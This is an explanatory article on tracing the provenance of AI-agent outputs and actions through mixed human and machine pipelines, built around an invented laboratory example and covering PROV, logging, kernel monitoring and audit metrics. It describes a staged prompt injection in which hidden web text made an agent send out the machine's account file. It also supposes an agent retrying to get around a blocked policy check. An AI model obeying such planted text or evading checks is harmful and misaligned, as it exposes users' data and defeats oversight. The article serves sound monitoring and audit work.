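# Tracking the Lineage of AI-Generated Data and Actions Through Pipelines of People and Machines

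## What a lineage record is and what accountability asks of it

Data provenance is the record of where an item of data came from and which steps, people and software produced it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defines it similarly in *PROV-Overview* (2013) and adds that the record is for judging the item's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. An item's lineage is the part of its provenance that records the chain of earlier items and actions the item depends on. Database researchers often use the two words interchangeably, as Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan do in their survey *Provenance in Databases* (2009).

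Cheney and colleagues connect the need for such records to a loss of central control. People used to trust a database because they assumed that competent staff looked after it. Online, anyone can copy, move and combine data, and the person who receives a query result has no such staff to rely on. AI has added more steps. One program may extract a number from a document, a person may correct it, a database may filter it, and a second program may use the result to write a sentence in a report. If the sentence is wrong, someone has to trace the error back through all of those steps.

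The programs at either end of that chain are AI agents, software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model by itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how the model uses tools. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name and arguments. Other software runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, often with another request, until it makes no more tool calls.

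That other software handles the requests and results, so keeping a trace (a time-ordered log of what the system did) is fairly easy. It is harder to record how one result leads to the next request. A model generates each response from the text in its context window, which includes its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a conversation gets close to that limit, software can summarise the older parts or clear out old tool results. So a request may be based on one line among thousands of pages, or on a summary of a document that is no longer in the window, and nothing in the request identifies that source.

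### The assay pipeline

In an invented example, two AI agents, two people and a database handle the result of an assay, a laboratory test that measures how much of a substance a sample contains. A sample passes if any reading for it is above a limit of 4.0.

| Step | Who or what acts | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Extraction agent A | Instrument file f1, technician's note n1 | Row r1: sample S7, 4.2 |
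| e2 | A chemist | Row r1 | Corrected row r2: sample S7, 4.8 |
| e3 | A database query | Row r2, a hand-entered second reading r3 (S7, 4.6), the limit t1 (4.0) | Result q1: the samples with any reading above t1, S7 among them |
| e4 | Report agent B | Result q1, web page w1 | Claim c1: "S7 passes" |
| e5 | A manager | Claim c1 | Approval of c1 |

Note n1 contains the instrument's calibration, the factor that converts its raw signal into a concentration. After the manager approves c1, the calibration turns out to be wrong. This leaves the laboratory with four questions, and a method of recording lineage is useful to the extent that it helps answer them.

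The table doesn't show whether c1 depended on n1. Agent A had the note in its context window but may have taken 4.2 straight from the instrument file. The table also doesn't show how the chemist got 4.8. The chemist may have worked it out with the same bad calibration or measured the sample again. A new measurement would cut the path from n1 at step e2.

Claim c1 can still stand without r2, even though it depends on that bad note. The second reading, 4.6, is above the limit on its own, so S7 would stay in q1 even if the laboratory threw r2 out. That holds only if r3 is sound. Somebody typed r3 in, and if its reading came from the same instrument under the same calibration, the laboratory would have to throw out r3 too.

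To find out what else it must withdraw, the laboratory has to trace forwards from n1 to every row that agent A wrote with the note in view, then to the queries over those rows and the reports that used them.

The people who might be accountable for the claim include the technician who recorded the calibration, the chemist who overwrote the agent's number, the manager who approved it, and whoever decided to give this work to two agents.

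### Why a log is not a dependency record

The order of steps is a poor guide to lineage, even in a good trace that records all five of the laboratory's steps with their times, inputs and outputs. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool call may reuse something from many steps earlier, while two neighbouring calls may have nothing to do with each other. It also finds that agent logs rarely contain dependency edges, which are recorded links showing that one item or step relied on another.

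Their prototype reconstructs the edges afterwards. It draws an edge where the arguments of a later call contain an identifier, file name or web address that an earlier call returned. Where the two calls merely share a value or a search term, it stores a candidate edge. A language model may then propose changes to the graph. The program keeps exact matches, candidates and model-made edits distinct, so a reader can discount the weaker ones. In the assay pipeline, agent B would probably have to name q1 to fetch it, which would give an exact match at e4. The 4.8 that the chemist typed matches nothing earlier. Wu and colleagues have marked up 10 traces by hand, with 234 true edges, to evaluate the method, and so far they describe the results only as promising.

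*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) describes a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and confirms it. If the price goes stale before the confirmation, the booking fails even though every step ran in the right order, so even a complete log would not reveal the fault. *GRADE* therefore grades each dependency edge by how it is known. An edge is observed if the trace contains the access, as when a step edits a named file. It is declared if developers added logging for reads and writes that the raw trace omits. Otherwise it is inferred under a stated assumption, the weakest being that every step used everything before it. Under that assumption, c1 in the laboratory example automatically depends on n1, along with anything else agent A happened to open. Even an observed edge establishes only that two steps touched the same resource, which is weaker than showing that one relied on the other.

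Zhao tested whether reconstructed dependency edges help predict which agent runs will fail, using six collections of runs that covered database tasks, software engineering and web browsing. On three of the six, summary measures of the edges improved prediction beyond simple counts such as the number of steps. Zhao then built counterfeit graphs in which each step kept its number of dependencies but pointed to different earlier steps, and these predicted failures about as well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reconstructed graph scored 0.665 and the counterfeit 0.654 on one collection of database tasks, and 0.804 and 0.811 on a software engineering collection. After correction for multiple tests, the reconstructed and counterfeit graphs did not differ significantly on any of the six collections. The test had limited sensitivity, because two of the four summary measures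 cannot change under this kind of rewiring. Even so, a reconstructed graph's ability to predict failures does not show that its edges point to the right steps.

Logs can also miss the dependencies between components, even when they record each component in detail, according to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026). Here, the logs for agents A and B could both be perfect, and the chemist's correction still wouldn't appear in either.

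*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter still about time. Its scheme for agent provenance has nine kinds of relation and deliberately leaves out coming later, which it records only as a timestamp on a step. Its distinctions between use, dependence and support matter for the laboratory. Agent A used n1 if it opened the note, and the software that runs the agent can log that. r1 depended on n1 if it would have come out differently without the note. Logs can't show this, and finding out takes something like a rerun with the note removed. n1 supports the figure of 4.2 if its content justifies that figure. A false note can cause an action while supporting nothing. The laboratory therefore needs experiments or close tracking to find out whether c1 depended on n1, and someone has to examine the remaining evidence to find out whether c1 still stands.

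### Which inputs, combined how, copied from where

Step e3 allows much more precise answers than the other steps because it is a database query. Queries follow fixed rules, so we can work out exactly which stored rows produced which results. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a query result. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the result's presence in the output. Where-provenance is the place in the source that a value came from. Later work added how-provenance, which describes how the inputs combined.

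Cheney and colleagues explain data provenance with the example of a travel website. One table lists travel agencies with their phone numbers, another lists tours, and a query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that runs boat tours. The result includes an agency called BayTours, which runs two boat tours, to Santa Cruz and Monterey. The BayTours row in the agency table, together with either tour's row, is enough to put the agency in the result. Each of these two sufficient sets of rows is called a witness, and the why-provenance of the BayTours result consists of both witnesses. An older formal notion, also called lineage, pools all three rows and so loses the fact that one boat tour would have been enough. The where-provenance of the phone number is the single cell it was copied from, in the phone column of the BayTours row.

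How-provenance is more detailed than why-provenance. Another query on the same website lists the cities where agencies offer tours, assuming that each agency offers tours in its home city. BayTours is based in San Francisco and also runs a cable car tour there, so the query produces San Francisco in two ways, one of which uses the BayTours agency row twice. The witnesses in why-provenance are sets, which cannot show that a row was used twice. Provenance semirings, an algebra for labelling data, record how many times each row was used.

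In step e3, the entry for S7 in q1 has two witnesses, r2 with the limit t1 and r3 with the limit t1. If r2 is removed, one witness is left, so S7 stays. A reader couldn't tell from the pooled list of r2, r3 and t1 whether losing r2 mattered. If the query returns only sample names, where-provenance traces the text "S7" in q1 to the name column of r2 and r3. It leaves out the figure 4.8, although that is one of the two numbers that got the sample through.

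These records also depend on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues show two queries that always return identical rows but differ in the where-provenance of the agency's name, because one takes the name from the agencies table and the other from the tours table. Rewriting a query in an equivalent form can also change its witnesses, but not its minimal witnesses, which contain no unnecessary rows. A laboratory that rewrote e3 to make it faster could therefore change parts of its provenance without changing any results.

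None of this carries over directly to the rest of the pipeline. Step e3 runs a query, but a language model carries out e1 and e4, and a chemist carries out e2. There are no fixed rules for computing a witness for what the model or the chemist wrote.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Determining who answers for c1 takes more than lineage. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this, and the paper divides it into five dimensions. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from that evidence and reaching a verdict.

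Their running example is a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf, after which the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the log contains the database query and the email, but does not show that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent tried again with altered text, or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor with only the log cannot tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or got around the check. Nian and colleagues report that agent records often omit or barely represent retries, approvals and handovers from one agent to another.

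They therefore allow an audit a third verdict, undecided, for when the record cannot establish either compliance or violation. They prove that if a rule depends on information that no relevant log entry includes, the rule stays undecided however many events the log contains. Suppose the laboratory requires anyone who approves a pass to have looked at the calibration first. If the entry for e5 contains only the manager's name and a time, the log does not show whether the manager kept the rule, and more detail about the four earlier steps would not help.

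*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about European Union institutions, gives an older and more demanding definition of accountability, meant to be narrow enough to test. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who is a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it.

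The two definitions give different results for the laboratory. Nian and colleagues look for a responsible component or chain of components, and a component may be software, so "agent B wrote c1 from q1 and w1" could be part of a proper finding. That record would be of little use under Bovens's definition, because a client or regulator cannot summon agent B. They would most obviously summon the manager, who could fairly reply that c1 arrived with no sign of a technician's calibration several steps earlier. They would then have to question whoever set the pipeline up that way.

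## How the steps of a pipeline are recorded

Checking c1, the claim that sample S7 passes, depends on records that people or software made while the pipeline was running. A developer can add recording code to the pipeline's own programs. An administrator can monitor those programs from outside, through the operating system or the network. If nobody did either, an analyst can try to work out which step used which result from whatever ordinary logs exist.

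### Recording code inside the pipeline

Flowcept is an open-source system that collects provenance from scientific computing. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to AI agents. A developer puts a decorator, a one-line marker, above a Python function. Each time the function runs, Flowcept stores its inputs, outputs and details such as which machine it ran on. Another decorator records the same information for an agent's tools and attaches the agent's identifier.

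Flowcept records model calls separately because a function often builds its prompt internally, where recording the function's inputs and outputs would miss it. The developer sends model calls through a wrapper called FlowceptLLM, which stores the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. When a tool relies on a model's response, Flowcept links the tool's record to the record of that call.

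These records come from many programs, often on different machines. Each program sends its records to a message broker, software that receives and forwards messages. A central consolidation service picks them up, converts them to a common format based on the W3C's provenance standard, and stores them in one database. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* lists only two types of stored record. A workflow record describes a whole run, and a task record describes one piece of work, including what it used and generated. Identifiers link the records to each other.

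In the laboratory, a developer could decorate agent A's extraction function and wrap its model. The record of e1 would then show f1 and n1 as inputs and r1 as the output. The stored prompt would contain the whole calibration note, which would settle whether the agent had it. Souza and colleagues want to use such records to identify which specific input led an agent to a decision. That is harder, and here the record would only narrow the candidates to everything in the prompt.

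This recording also covers only the decorated code. If A's tool starts a script that opens another file, Flowcept stores the tool's inputs and outputs but normally not that file. A model call that bypasses the wrapper leaves no record of its prompt. The chemist corrects r1 in a database program and so runs none of the decorated functions. Flowcept can also collect records from some databases and file systems, so the laboratory might still capture the change from 4.2 to 4.8, but not where 4.8 came from.

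OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, takes a more general approach. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* defines a trace by the spans it contains. A span records one operation, with a name, start and finish times, descriptive attributes and the identifier of a parent span. When one program calls another, it passes these identifiers along, so that spans from both programs join the same trace. (OpenTelemetry's "trace" is thus a tree of operations, which has more structure than a plain time-ordered log.)

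OpenTelemetry is also writing conventions for AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for agents and the frameworks that run them. Both have the status "Development". Under the agent conventions, existing recording code should not switch to newer versions of the conventions by default, so two systems may describe the same kind of step differently.

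The parent of a span is normally the operation that started it, and the parent often lasts until the child has finished. Suppose agent B's run at e4 is a parent span with three children: fetching q1, fetching the web page w1, and the model call that writes c1. The trace shows that all three belong to B's run, but it doesn't connect the fetch of q1 to the model call that used it, because the two are siblings. If B had fetched another web page and ignored it, the trace would record that fetch in the same way, as another child of B's run.

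OpenTelemetry has an optional field, called a link, that can connect a span to any other causally related span. Its documentation suggests links for batch jobs, where one operation handles items from several requests. A developer could add a link from the model call to the fetching of q1. But the code can only detect what was in the prompt, so it would have to add the same link for the ignored web page.

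Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, make this kind of recording easier to set up. They wrote adapters for nine agent frameworks that turn each framework's events into OpenTelemetry-compatible spans, so nobody has to write logging code for each agent. They describe the resulting trace as causal as well as chronological. It is causal in that it records which operation started which, whereas the laboratory needs to know which data affected which result.

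### Watching from the operating system

An agent can bypass recording code in its framework by running a single shell command, as Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight*. But every request to open a file, start a program or use the network must still go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight uses a Linux feature called eBPF to attach small programs to events in the Linux kernel and log what the agent and its descendant processes do there.

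Kernel events say little about purpose. The log of an agent saving a data analysis script looks much like the log of a hijacked agent saving malware. AgentSight therefore captures the agent's exchanges with its model as well. It does this inside encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, at the point where the text is still readable. It then matches model responses to kernel events using three clues:

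- whether the process that acted descends from the agent's process
- whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response
- whether a file name, web address or command from the response turns up in the action

A second language model reads the matched events and judges whether they look suspicious.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent download and build a project whose instructions pointed to a web page with hidden text. The hidden text made the agent read the machine's file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and covered the whole chain from the web page to the outgoing data. The second model gave this chain a high attack score.

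Zheng and colleagues write that their clues "definitively establish causal relationships", which seems too strong. They staged a single attack and give no error rate for the matching. An agent with several jobs running could act within half a second of an unrelated response. A job that it scheduled for later would fall outside the window, leaving only the other two clues.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks which processes and files trace back to an agent, without trying to recover purpose. Its monitor, which also uses eBPF, marks these processes and files and spreads the mark by four rules. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it. A marked process passes the mark to any file it writes. A marked file passes the mark to any process that reads it. When a marked process ends, the process that started it gets the mark too. Only successful operations count,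 and a renamed file keeps its mark.

These rules can follow a chain through a file, even if an unrelated program reads the file much later. In a controlled scenario, Cui and colleagues reconstructed such a chain that was missing from the application's own trace. The drawback is that the monitor marks too much. By design, the rule about ending processes links the two processes whether or not any data passed between them.

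Suppose agent A saves r1 in an ordinary file and the chemist opens that file in a spreadsheet program. The program now has the mark, and so does every file the chemist saves from that session, including results for samples that A never handled. Even if the chemist had measured S7 again and typed in the new reading, r2 would have the mark. If r1 is in a database, the mark can instead be lost, because A would typically send the row to the database over a connection rather than write the file itself, and the four rules cover only processes and regular files.

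### Working out the links afterwards

AgentTrails, the prototype that reconstructs dependency edges from finished logs, needs no preparation. Wu and colleagues build a graph with one kind of node for tool calls and another for their inputs and outputs. Linking a call to its outputs is easy because the log stores them together, but finding which later calls used those outputs is hard.

The program's rule for exact matches has a short formal version. Let K(o) be the set of identifiers in an output o, and refs(c) the set of references in the arguments of a later call c. The program adds an edge from o to c if

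K(o) ∩ refs(c) ≠ ∅

that is, if the two sets overlap. Because the output must come before the call, the graph can't contain loops.

Weaker matches, such as a shared value or column name, are only candidates. When the language model proposes an edit based on them, the program accepts the edit only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and joins the right kinds of node. These checks exclude impossible edges, but a wrong edge that is plausible would still pass.

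Wu and colleagues, who presented the system at a VLDB 2026 workshop, report no accuracy figures for their hand-marked traces and say a full evaluation is under way. They also haven't assessed the method on very long traces.

Hand-marked edges matter because the rules for drawing edges vary so much. Zhao tested whether reconstructed edges predict failed runs and had to use different rules for different logs. In one collection of database tasks, the log didn't show which earlier read a write had used, so Zhao linked each important write to every earlier read. For files and web pages, Zhao linked each access to the previous access to the same resource. Zhao also tried a chain that joined every step to the one before it, ignoring the content of the log. This chain predicted failure better than the reconstructed graph on three of the six collections.

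In the assay pipeline, the call that writes r1 contains "S7" and "4.2" but probably no file name, so the exact rule wouldn't link r1 to f1 or n1. If the instrument file already contained the final value 4.2, the shared value would make f1 a candidate. But if agent A got 4.2 by multiplying a raw signal by the factor in n1, that number appears in no earlier output. The sample's name might still suggest f1, but nothing would suggest n1. Matching is therefore weakest when the bad calibration did affect the result, which is the case that worries the laboratory.

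The table compares what the three approaches would capture of four events, two of which take place partly or wholly outside the software.

| Event | Recording code | Kernel monitoring | Reconstruction from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A writes r1 with n1 in its prompt | The full prompt, but not which part led to 4.2 | The opening of the note's file | Perhaps a candidate link to f1; a link to n1 only if the note and the row share a value |
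| Agent A runs a script that leaves a file, and agent B reads the file | The command that started the script | The whole chain through the file | A link, if A's logged output and B's request both contain the file's name |
| Someone pastes the reading 4.6 from an email into r3 | Nothing, unless the entry form has recording code | A write to the database's files, but not the pasting | Nothing, because the email is in no agent's log |
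| The technician phones the chemist with a new calibration factor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### How much of a run the record covers

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, proposes measures for gaps like these. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant steps that left any trace in the record, and each organisation decides which steps are relevant. Record fidelity covers only the steps that left a trace. Each step's score is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct it that were recorded, and record fidelity is the average of these scores. A system that logs every tool call without its arguments or results would score 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

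Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of a run's phases that an auditor can identify from the record. A phase is a stretch of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as drafting, retrying or approval. Missing one phase in ten could mean missing one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues add a fourth measure, gap burden, which is the total length of the missing phases.

Suppose all five steps of the assay pipeline are relevant, and each needs four fields: who acted, what went in, what came out and when. The laboratory has complete records of e1, e3 and e4. For e5 it has only the manager's name and a time, and for e2 it has nothing. The action coverage rate is 4/5, or 0.8. Record fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. If each step is its own phase, phase coverage is 0.8 and the gap burden is one step. These scores are fairly high even though the missing step, e2, is the one where the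 chemist replaced 4.2 with 4.8.

Calculating the scores requires a full list of what happened, which a record with gaps can't provide. Nian and colleagues accept that phase coverage doesn't distinguish a phase that never took place from one that went unrecorded, and they suggest that systems may have to log when each phase begins and ends. They give no guidance on what score is good enough. The measures also don't count dependency edges, so a record could score perfectly and still not show whether r1 relied on n1.

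Software that intercepts tool calls before they run can help records cover more phases of a call. Nian and colleagues describe one such program, Aegis, which records whether it allowed a call, blocked it or held it for a person to approve, so a blocked first attempt stays on record. Aegis identifies the program that made the call, but it doesn't capture the full chain of who delegated the task.

### When the logs are missing

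If someone pastes agent B's report into an email, the logs don't go with it. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could tell from the text alone which agent wrote which part. Their method is a form of watermarking. A language model writes by scoring possible next tokens, and the method adjusts these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. An auditor who has all the keys slides a 64-token window along the text, checks which agent's pattern fits best in each window, and looks for places where the best fit changes.

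In the first experiment, groups of four, five or six agents worked in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine settings. All the agents used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent using only the final text. Two language models that divided up the text without any hidden signal scored below 33%. But a statistical model that compared passages with a prototype for each agent reached 73–77%, also without a hidden signal, and two existing watermarks reached 74–84% when each agent had its own key. The new method beat the better of those watermarks by 2 to 7 percentage points in every setting.

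The second experiment tested whether this helps assign responsibility. It used Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by groups of agents, in which annotators had marked the agent at fault and the decisive step. The evaluation mainly covered 126 of these runs. Nian, Cao and colleagues damaged the transcripts in two ways, by removing the agents' names or by joining the text and cutting it at random points. They then asked a small language model to name the agent at fault, using three methods of going through the transcript. The table gives the range of the model's accuracy across these methods.

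| Transcript | Without the hidden signal | With the hidden signal |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |
| Text cut up at random points | 25–34% | 35–37% |

With the names removed, the signal helped a lot, but the model still blamed the wrong agent about three times in four. It found the decisive step in only 4–15% of cases with the signal and 3–10% without it. Even with undamaged transcripts, it named the right agent little more than half the time at best. A stronger model might do better.

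The method works only if every agent applies its key while writing. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the signal. Ordinary rewriting also weakens the signal. In a test where the auditor already knew where each agent's text began and ended, translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Replacing a tenth of the segments with text that had no signal lowered it by about as much.

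Claim c1 is two words long, far too short for a 64-token window. In a longer report, the method might show that agent B wrote a paragraph, but not that B relied on q1 to write it. If the manager added a sentence, the auditor would probably credit it to one of the agents, because the method picks the best-fitting agent and has no category for a person.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues treat these experiments as evidence about who wrote what, not about whether anyone followed the rules. They also say that no later analysis can recover a detail that left no trace in the surviving material. For example, the chemist's reason for typing 4.8 is lost unless the chemist wrote it down or still remembers it.

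## Provenance as a graph: W3C PROV and its extension to AI agents

Kernel monitors, recording code and reconstruction programs all produce records in their own formats, and tracing c1 may mean following it through several formats. W3C published a common format called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the data model, which sets out the kinds of things a provenance record can contain and the links between them. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) restates the model as an ontology, a formal vocabulary that programs on the web can share. De Nies (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, gives rules for checking a record and drawing conclusions from it.

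A PROV record is a graph with three classes of node. An Entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a database row, a car or an idea. An Activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An Agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another Agent's activity. An Agent can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the chemist and agent B are both PROV Agents.

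Because a PROV entity has "fixed aspects," the laboratory must record step e2 with two entities. The chemist changed the reading from 4.2 to 4.8, so r1 describes the row before the change and r2 describes it after, even if the database held a single row throughout.

Seven relations make up the core of the model. Their names are in the past tense because they describe what happened.

| Relation, with an example | Meaning |
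|---|---|
| used(e1, n1) | Step e1 began to use the note n1 |
| wasGeneratedBy(r1, e1) | e1 produced r1 |
| wasDerivedFrom(r2, r1) | r2 is a transformation or update of r1, or someone built it from r1 |
| wasInformedBy(e2, e1) | e2 used something that e1 generated |
| wasAssociatedWith(e2, chemist) | The chemist had a role in e2 |
| wasAttributedTo(c1, agentB) | c1 is the work of agent B |
| actedOnBehalfOf(agentB, laboratory) | Agent B worked for the laboratory, which keeps some responsibility |

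### The assay pipeline in PROV

Here is the pipeline in PROV-N, W3C's notation for human readers. The manager's approval at e5 needs its own name, p1, and the laboratory appears as the organisation that both AI agents work for.

```
used(e1, f1)   used(e1, n1)   wasGeneratedBy(r1, e1)
used(e2, r1)   wasGeneratedBy(r2, e2)
used(e3, r2)   used(e3, r3)   used(e3, t1)   wasGeneratedBy(q1, e3)
used(e4, q1)   used(e4, w1)   wasGeneratedBy(c1, e4)
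used(e5, c1)   wasGeneratedBy(p1, e5)

wasAssociatedWith(e1, agentA)
wasAssociatedWith(e2, chemist)
wasAssociatedWith(e4, agentB)
wasAssociatedWith(e5, manager)
actedOnBehalfOf(agentA, laboratory, e1)
actedOnBehalfOf(agentB, laboratory, e4)
```

To trace c1 backwards, a program looks for the activity that generated c1, collects everything that activity used, and then does the same for each of those items. If S(x) is the set of things used by the activity that generated x, the program finds

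S(c1) = {q1, w1}, S(q1) = {r2, r3, t1}, S(r2) = {r1}, S(r1) = {f1, n1}.

The backward query returns eight entities, including the faulty note n1. It stops at f1, n1, r3, t1 and w1 because the record doesn't include the activities that generated them.

The forward query starts from n1 and returns everything with n1 somewhere in its past, which is r1, r2, q1, c1 and p1. These are the things for the laboratory to check.

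The second reading, r3, isn't on the list, even though it may have come from the same instrument under the same calibration. De Nies's rules let a program conclude that some activity generated r3, because every entity has a beginning. But that activity and its inputs are unknown, so the forward query has no path to r3.

De Nies's rules also rule out some impossible histories. For example, if one log lists r2 as derived from q1 and another lists q1 as derived from r2, each would have to be older than the other, so the combined record is invalid. A valid record can still be false, because the rules check only for consistency.

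### PROV-AGENT

PROV has no category for a prompt or a call to a model, but developers can add their own subtypes as long as the standard terms keep their meaning. ProvONE adds terms for scientific workflow systems, PROV-ML for training and evaluating machine learning models, and PROV-DfA for people who steer a workflow while it runs. PROV-AGENT, by Souza and colleagues, adds terms for AI agents. Some of its terms come from the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and their tools.

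In PROV-AGENT, an AIAgent is a kind of PROV Agent. Two kinds of activity are specific to agents: an AgentTool is one execution of a tool, and an AIModelInvocation is one call to a model. The call uses a Prompt and an AIModel, which describes the model, and it generates ResponseData. Suppose agent A extracts the reading with a tool that calls a language model. In place of e1, the record would then contain:

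```
wasAssociatedWith(tool1, agentA)
used(tool1, f1)   used(tool1, n1)
wasInformedBy(tool1, call1)
used(call1, prompt1)   used(call1, model1)
wasGeneratedBy(response1, call1)   wasAttributedTo(response1, agentA)
wasGeneratedBy(r1, tool1)   wasAttributedTo(r1, agentA)
```

Ordinary steps such as the query e3 are Tasks, another kind of activity, and belong to Workflows and Campaigns. Tasks and agents' tools read and write the same kinds of data object, so a lineage query can trace e3 back into agent A's work without changing format. Souza and colleagues designed the model to allow this. Some agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but they typically keep those logs separate from the rest of the workflow.

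The tool is linked to the model call by wasInformedBy, which in PROV means that one activity used something the other generated, without naming what it was. The backward query above follows only used and wasGeneratedBy, so it would go from r1 through tool1 to f1 and n1 and never reach the prompt. It has to follow wasInformedBy as well.

Souza and colleagues also associate people and organisations only with campaigns, which is too broad to show that the chemist changed r1 at e2. The laboratory would have to add that in plain PROV. Their first implementation stores only an AI agent's identifier and name, although the model allows for more, such as the versions of the agent's tools. If someone replaced one of agent A's tools overnight, rows from before and after the change would point to the same agentA.

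### Use, derivation and chains of derivation

Both queries above treated n1 as a source of r1 because e1 used n1 and generated r1. Derivation in PROV requires that use and generation, but it also requires that n1 influenced r1. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. W3C leaves open how to determine whether one thing influenced another.

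De Nies's rules are consistent with this. If a record contains a derivation of r1 from n1 through e1, with the particular use and generation identified, a program may conclude that e1 used n1 and generated r1. No rule lets it conclude the derivation from the use and generation. Unless the record asserts a derivation, the rules require only that the use and generation both fall within the activity's lifetime, in either order. Agent A could have written r1 and then opened n1 for some other reason, and the record of e1 would still be valid. Recording each model call separately, as PROV-AGENT does, deals with this problem of order because a model receives its whole prompt before it responds, but the model may still have ignored the note.

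De Nies includes no rule for concluding that r2 derived from n1, even if the laboratory establishes that r1 derived from n1 and that r2 derived from r1. Paul Groth explained in a 2013 email headed *Re: prov-o rec confusion* that W3C's working group could not agree on whether derivation is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one link to the next, because in some examples it doesn't obviously do so. Users who need a transitive version can define their own.

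This could easily happen in the assay pipeline if the chemist kept the sample's name from r1 but measured S7 again to get 4.8. Then r2 derives from r1 because of the name, and r1 derives from n1 because of the number, but nothing in r2 comes from n1. Treating each cell of the row as a separate entity would solve this but make the graph much larger. The relation wasInformedBy isn't transitive either, since the middle activity may have passed on its output before it received anything.

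So the eight entities from the backward query are the recorded things that could have affected c1, though some may have had no effect.

### Either reading would have been enough

Derivation is easier to establish for step e3, since the rules of the query are fixed. The laboratory can safely write:

```
wasDerivedFrom(q1, r2)
wasDerivedFrom(q1, r3)
wasDerivedFrom(q1, t1)
```

Suppose the laboratory had a stricter rule that passed a sample only if at least two readings were above the limit. S7 would still pass, with 4.8 and 4.6, and the query would read the same rows, so the PROV statements would be the same. But if the laboratory threw out r2, S7 would fail under the stricter rule and still pass under the actual one. The same graph therefore fits two situations that call for opposite decisions about c1.

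This comes from the basic form of a PROV record. De Nies describes it as a set of statements equivalent to one long formula joined by "and". In its formal semantics for PROV, W3C likewise treats each statement as an atomic formula, one that contains no smaller formulas. The model has no "or", so it cannot record that either r2 and t1 or r3 and t1 would have been enough.

The laboratory could approximate it in two ways. It could split e3 into two activities, one that used r2 and t1 and one that used r3 and t1, and record that both generated q1. De Nies's rules allow this as long as the two generations happened at the same moment. But the same record would also fit two programs that each produced half of q1. Alternatively, the laboratory could add its own attribute to each derivation to mark which inputs belong together. W3C assigns no meaning to user-defined attributes, so other PROV software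 could store the marks but not act on them. Provenance polynomials, from database theory, do record such alternatives.

### What the responsibility links leave out

The statement wasAssociatedWith(e5, manager) means that the manager had some role in the approval, possibly a small one. W3C's examples of association include both the chair of a panel discussion and a member of its audience. The laboratory can add a role, such as "approver", and a plan, such as its approval checklist. But a plan is a set of steps that a PROV Agent intended to carry out, so naming the checklist would not show that the manager completed it.

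To show that the manager checked the calibration, the laboratory could record used(e5, n1). But W3C defines usage as the beginning of use, so opening the note for a second would be enough to justify the statement. PROV has no statement for something that did not happen, so if used(e5, n1) is missing, the manager may have skipped the note or the software may have failed to log its use.

Recent work on AI reports similar gaps. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models don't specify how to represent corrections, rejected alternatives or human validation. According to *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), PROV-AGENT and similar formats focus on model calls and agents' actions and leave out the user's own assessment.

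PROV's delegation relation has limits too. From actedOnBehalfOf(agentB, laboratory, e4), a program can conclude that both agent B and the laboratory had a role in e4. W3C illustrates longer chains with a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record doesn't show how responsible each one is. The relation also has no standard field for what the delegate was allowed to do, such as which tables agent B could write to or when its authority ran out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that actedOnBehalfOf links correspond exactly to the chain of delegation, so recording provenance and reconstructing the chain are the same operation, but this is true only of who acted for whom.

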